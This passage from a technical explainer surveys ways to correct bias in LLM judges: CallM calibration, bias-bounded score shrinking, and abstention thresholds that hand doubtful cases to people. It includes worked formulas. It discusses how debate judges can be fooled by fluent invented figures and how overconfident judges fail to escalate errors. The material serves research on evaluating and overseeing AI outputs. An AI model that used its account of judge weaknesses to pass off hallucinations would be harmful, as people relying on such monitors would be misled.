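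CallM learns such corrections from comparisons that people have labelled. It uses a numerical representation of the two answers, so nobody has to list the biases in advance. With Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, the median error across datasets fell by about 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for self-preference. The largest reductions from the other corrections, which included averaging over both answer orders, were 36%, 22% and 31%. Telling CallM which answer was longer reduced the length error by another 32% on average.

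Accuracy also rose, by 4.6 points on average, because some corrected probabilities crossed 50% and reversed the verdict. The researchers prove a lower bound on this gain:

accuracy gain ≥ E[ |2f*(X) − 1| · 1(verdict changed) ] − ζ

f* is the corrected probability, and ζ depends on the calibration error that remains. If the correction changes 10% of verdicts and gives each new choice a probability of 70%, the first term is 0.10 × 0.4, or 4 points. Accuracy is certain to rise if ζ is smaller than that.

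The protection against unlisted biases covers only errors whose pattern the numerical representation captures, and it is weaker for rare groups. The labels record which answer people preferred, whether or not it was correct. If people liked fluent answers with invented figures, a calibrated judge would accurately predict that preference and keep choosing those answers. To calibrate a debate judge for hallucinations, a user would need debates labelled by which side was right, and probably new labels whenever training changed how the debaters argue.

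### Bounding the effect of a bias on scores

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a formal guarantee that needs no human labels. They first measure how much a judge's scores move when a response changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as new formatting. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The guarantee is

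Pr[ ‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ ] ≤ δ

D is a fixed batch of prompts and responses, and D′ is the same batch after a random irrelevant change to one response. M gives the adjusted scores, and the double bars denote the distance between the two lists of scores. In words, the chance that such a change moves the scores by more than τ is at most δ.

The proof assumes that the judge always gives the same scores to the same input and that the noise is independent of the change. It holds only for this batch and for the kinds of change the user measured, plus any unmeasured bias whose typical effect is no larger. The user must also know the true size of that effect, Δ, which is the root mean square of the change in scores. In practice they estimate it from a sample, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee can fail. Finally, the scores must shrink enough to satisfy

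τ > α · Δ · √(2/δ)

where α is the share of each score's distance from the centre that remains.

Suppose reformatting a response typically moves its score by 1 point, and the user wants at most a 2% chance of a change larger than 0.5. Since √(2/0.02) is 10, α must be below 0.05. Shrinking the scores toward a centre of 3 with α = 0.04 moves a false answer from 4 to 3.04 and a true answer from 2 to 2.96, so the false answer still scores higher. For a batch of 500 scores, the largest noise the theorem allows here has a standard deviation of about 0.003, which is too small to matter when the two answers are 0.08 apart. The theorem also allows noise as close to zero as the user likes, so the guarantee comes almost entirely from shrinking the scores.

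The guarantee therefore limits how far a bias can move a score but does not make the judge more likely to pick the right side, and Feuer and colleagues accept that it does not cover accuracy. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries, the adjusted rankings of four judges kept a 61% to 99% correlation with the original ones. The abstract gives τ as 0.5 for these results, but the experimental settings give 0.05. The correlation measures how much of the judge's original ranking was preserved, including any errors in it.

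The method suits scores that people read as quantities, because the compressed scale makes them less likely to give small differences much weight. It does little for a debate judge that only picks a winner.

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A judge can also abstain when it is unsure and leave the case to a person. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases the judge decides, and selective accuracy is the share of those it gets right:

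Coverage(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ t]

Selective accuracy(t) = Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ t and ŷᵢ = yᵢ] / Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ t]

N is the number of cases, cᵢ is the judge's confidence in its verdict on case i, t is the lowest confidence at which it gives a verdict, ŷᵢ is that verdict and yᵢ is the right answer.

Khan and colleagues applied a 75% confidence cut-off to their human judges' verdicts. This kept 65% of the verdicts (the coverage), and 94% of those were correct (the selective accuracy). The judges' overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the excluded verdicts were also correct and didn't need a second opinion.

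A calibration curve plots a judge's accuracy against its stated confidence, and a perfectly calibrated judge's curve would lie on the diagonal. The curves for Khan and colleagues' underconfident human judges lay above the diagonal, and those for their overconfident LLM judges lay below it. If a judge passes its low-confidence cases to a person, an underconfident judge will pass on too many and an overconfident judge too few. Passing on too few is worse if the aim is to catch hallucinations.

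Abstention works only if the judge's confidence is lower when its verdict is wrong, which calibration alone does not guarantee. A judge that reports 70% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the 30% that are wrong.

Newer judges' stated confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. The GPT-5.5 Chat agents in Ji's panels were less accurate when they were most confident than when they were moderately confident, so sending the less confident verdicts to a person would have left the less accurate ones unreviewed. In *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, calibration reduced Muse-Glimmer-30B's log loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes, by about 24% on average. On this evidence, a newer judge's stated confidence is not reliable enough for deciding which cases a person should see, at least until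 it has been calibrated on labelled cases of the same kind.

Disagreement between the verdicts in the two orders is another possible signal that doesn't depend on the judge's self-reports. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the LLMBar pairs in a single reading and on 62.3% in both orders. If it was equally accurate in each order and never declared a tie, it gave split verdicts on about 22% of the pairs and was right on about 80% of the rest. Abstaining on the split verdicts would therefore raise its accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points on the cases it decides. A judge from another model family could review the split cases first, since mixed-model panels gained more from discussion than single-model panels.

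Trust or Escalate, a method that Feuer and colleagues describe, sets the confidence threshold using human-labelled comparisons. It estimates confidence from how far several simulated annotators agree, and passes doubtful cases to a stronger model or abstains. Its guarantee is

P(judge agrees with a person | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. This is a promise about agreement with people, so it implies truth only where the people who supplied the labels could tell which answer was right.

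Abstention also assumes that the person can do better than the judge. In the TechCorp case, someone with the article could settle the question in a minute, but someone with only the debate transcript would face the same problem as the judge. A quote checker can catch an invented quotation however confident the judge is, but a judge that confidently accepts the $150 million figure in both orders would never refer the case to a person. To find such errors, someone would have to check the doubtful verdicts and a random sample of the confident ones against the source. That sample could also serve for the critic-judge audit.
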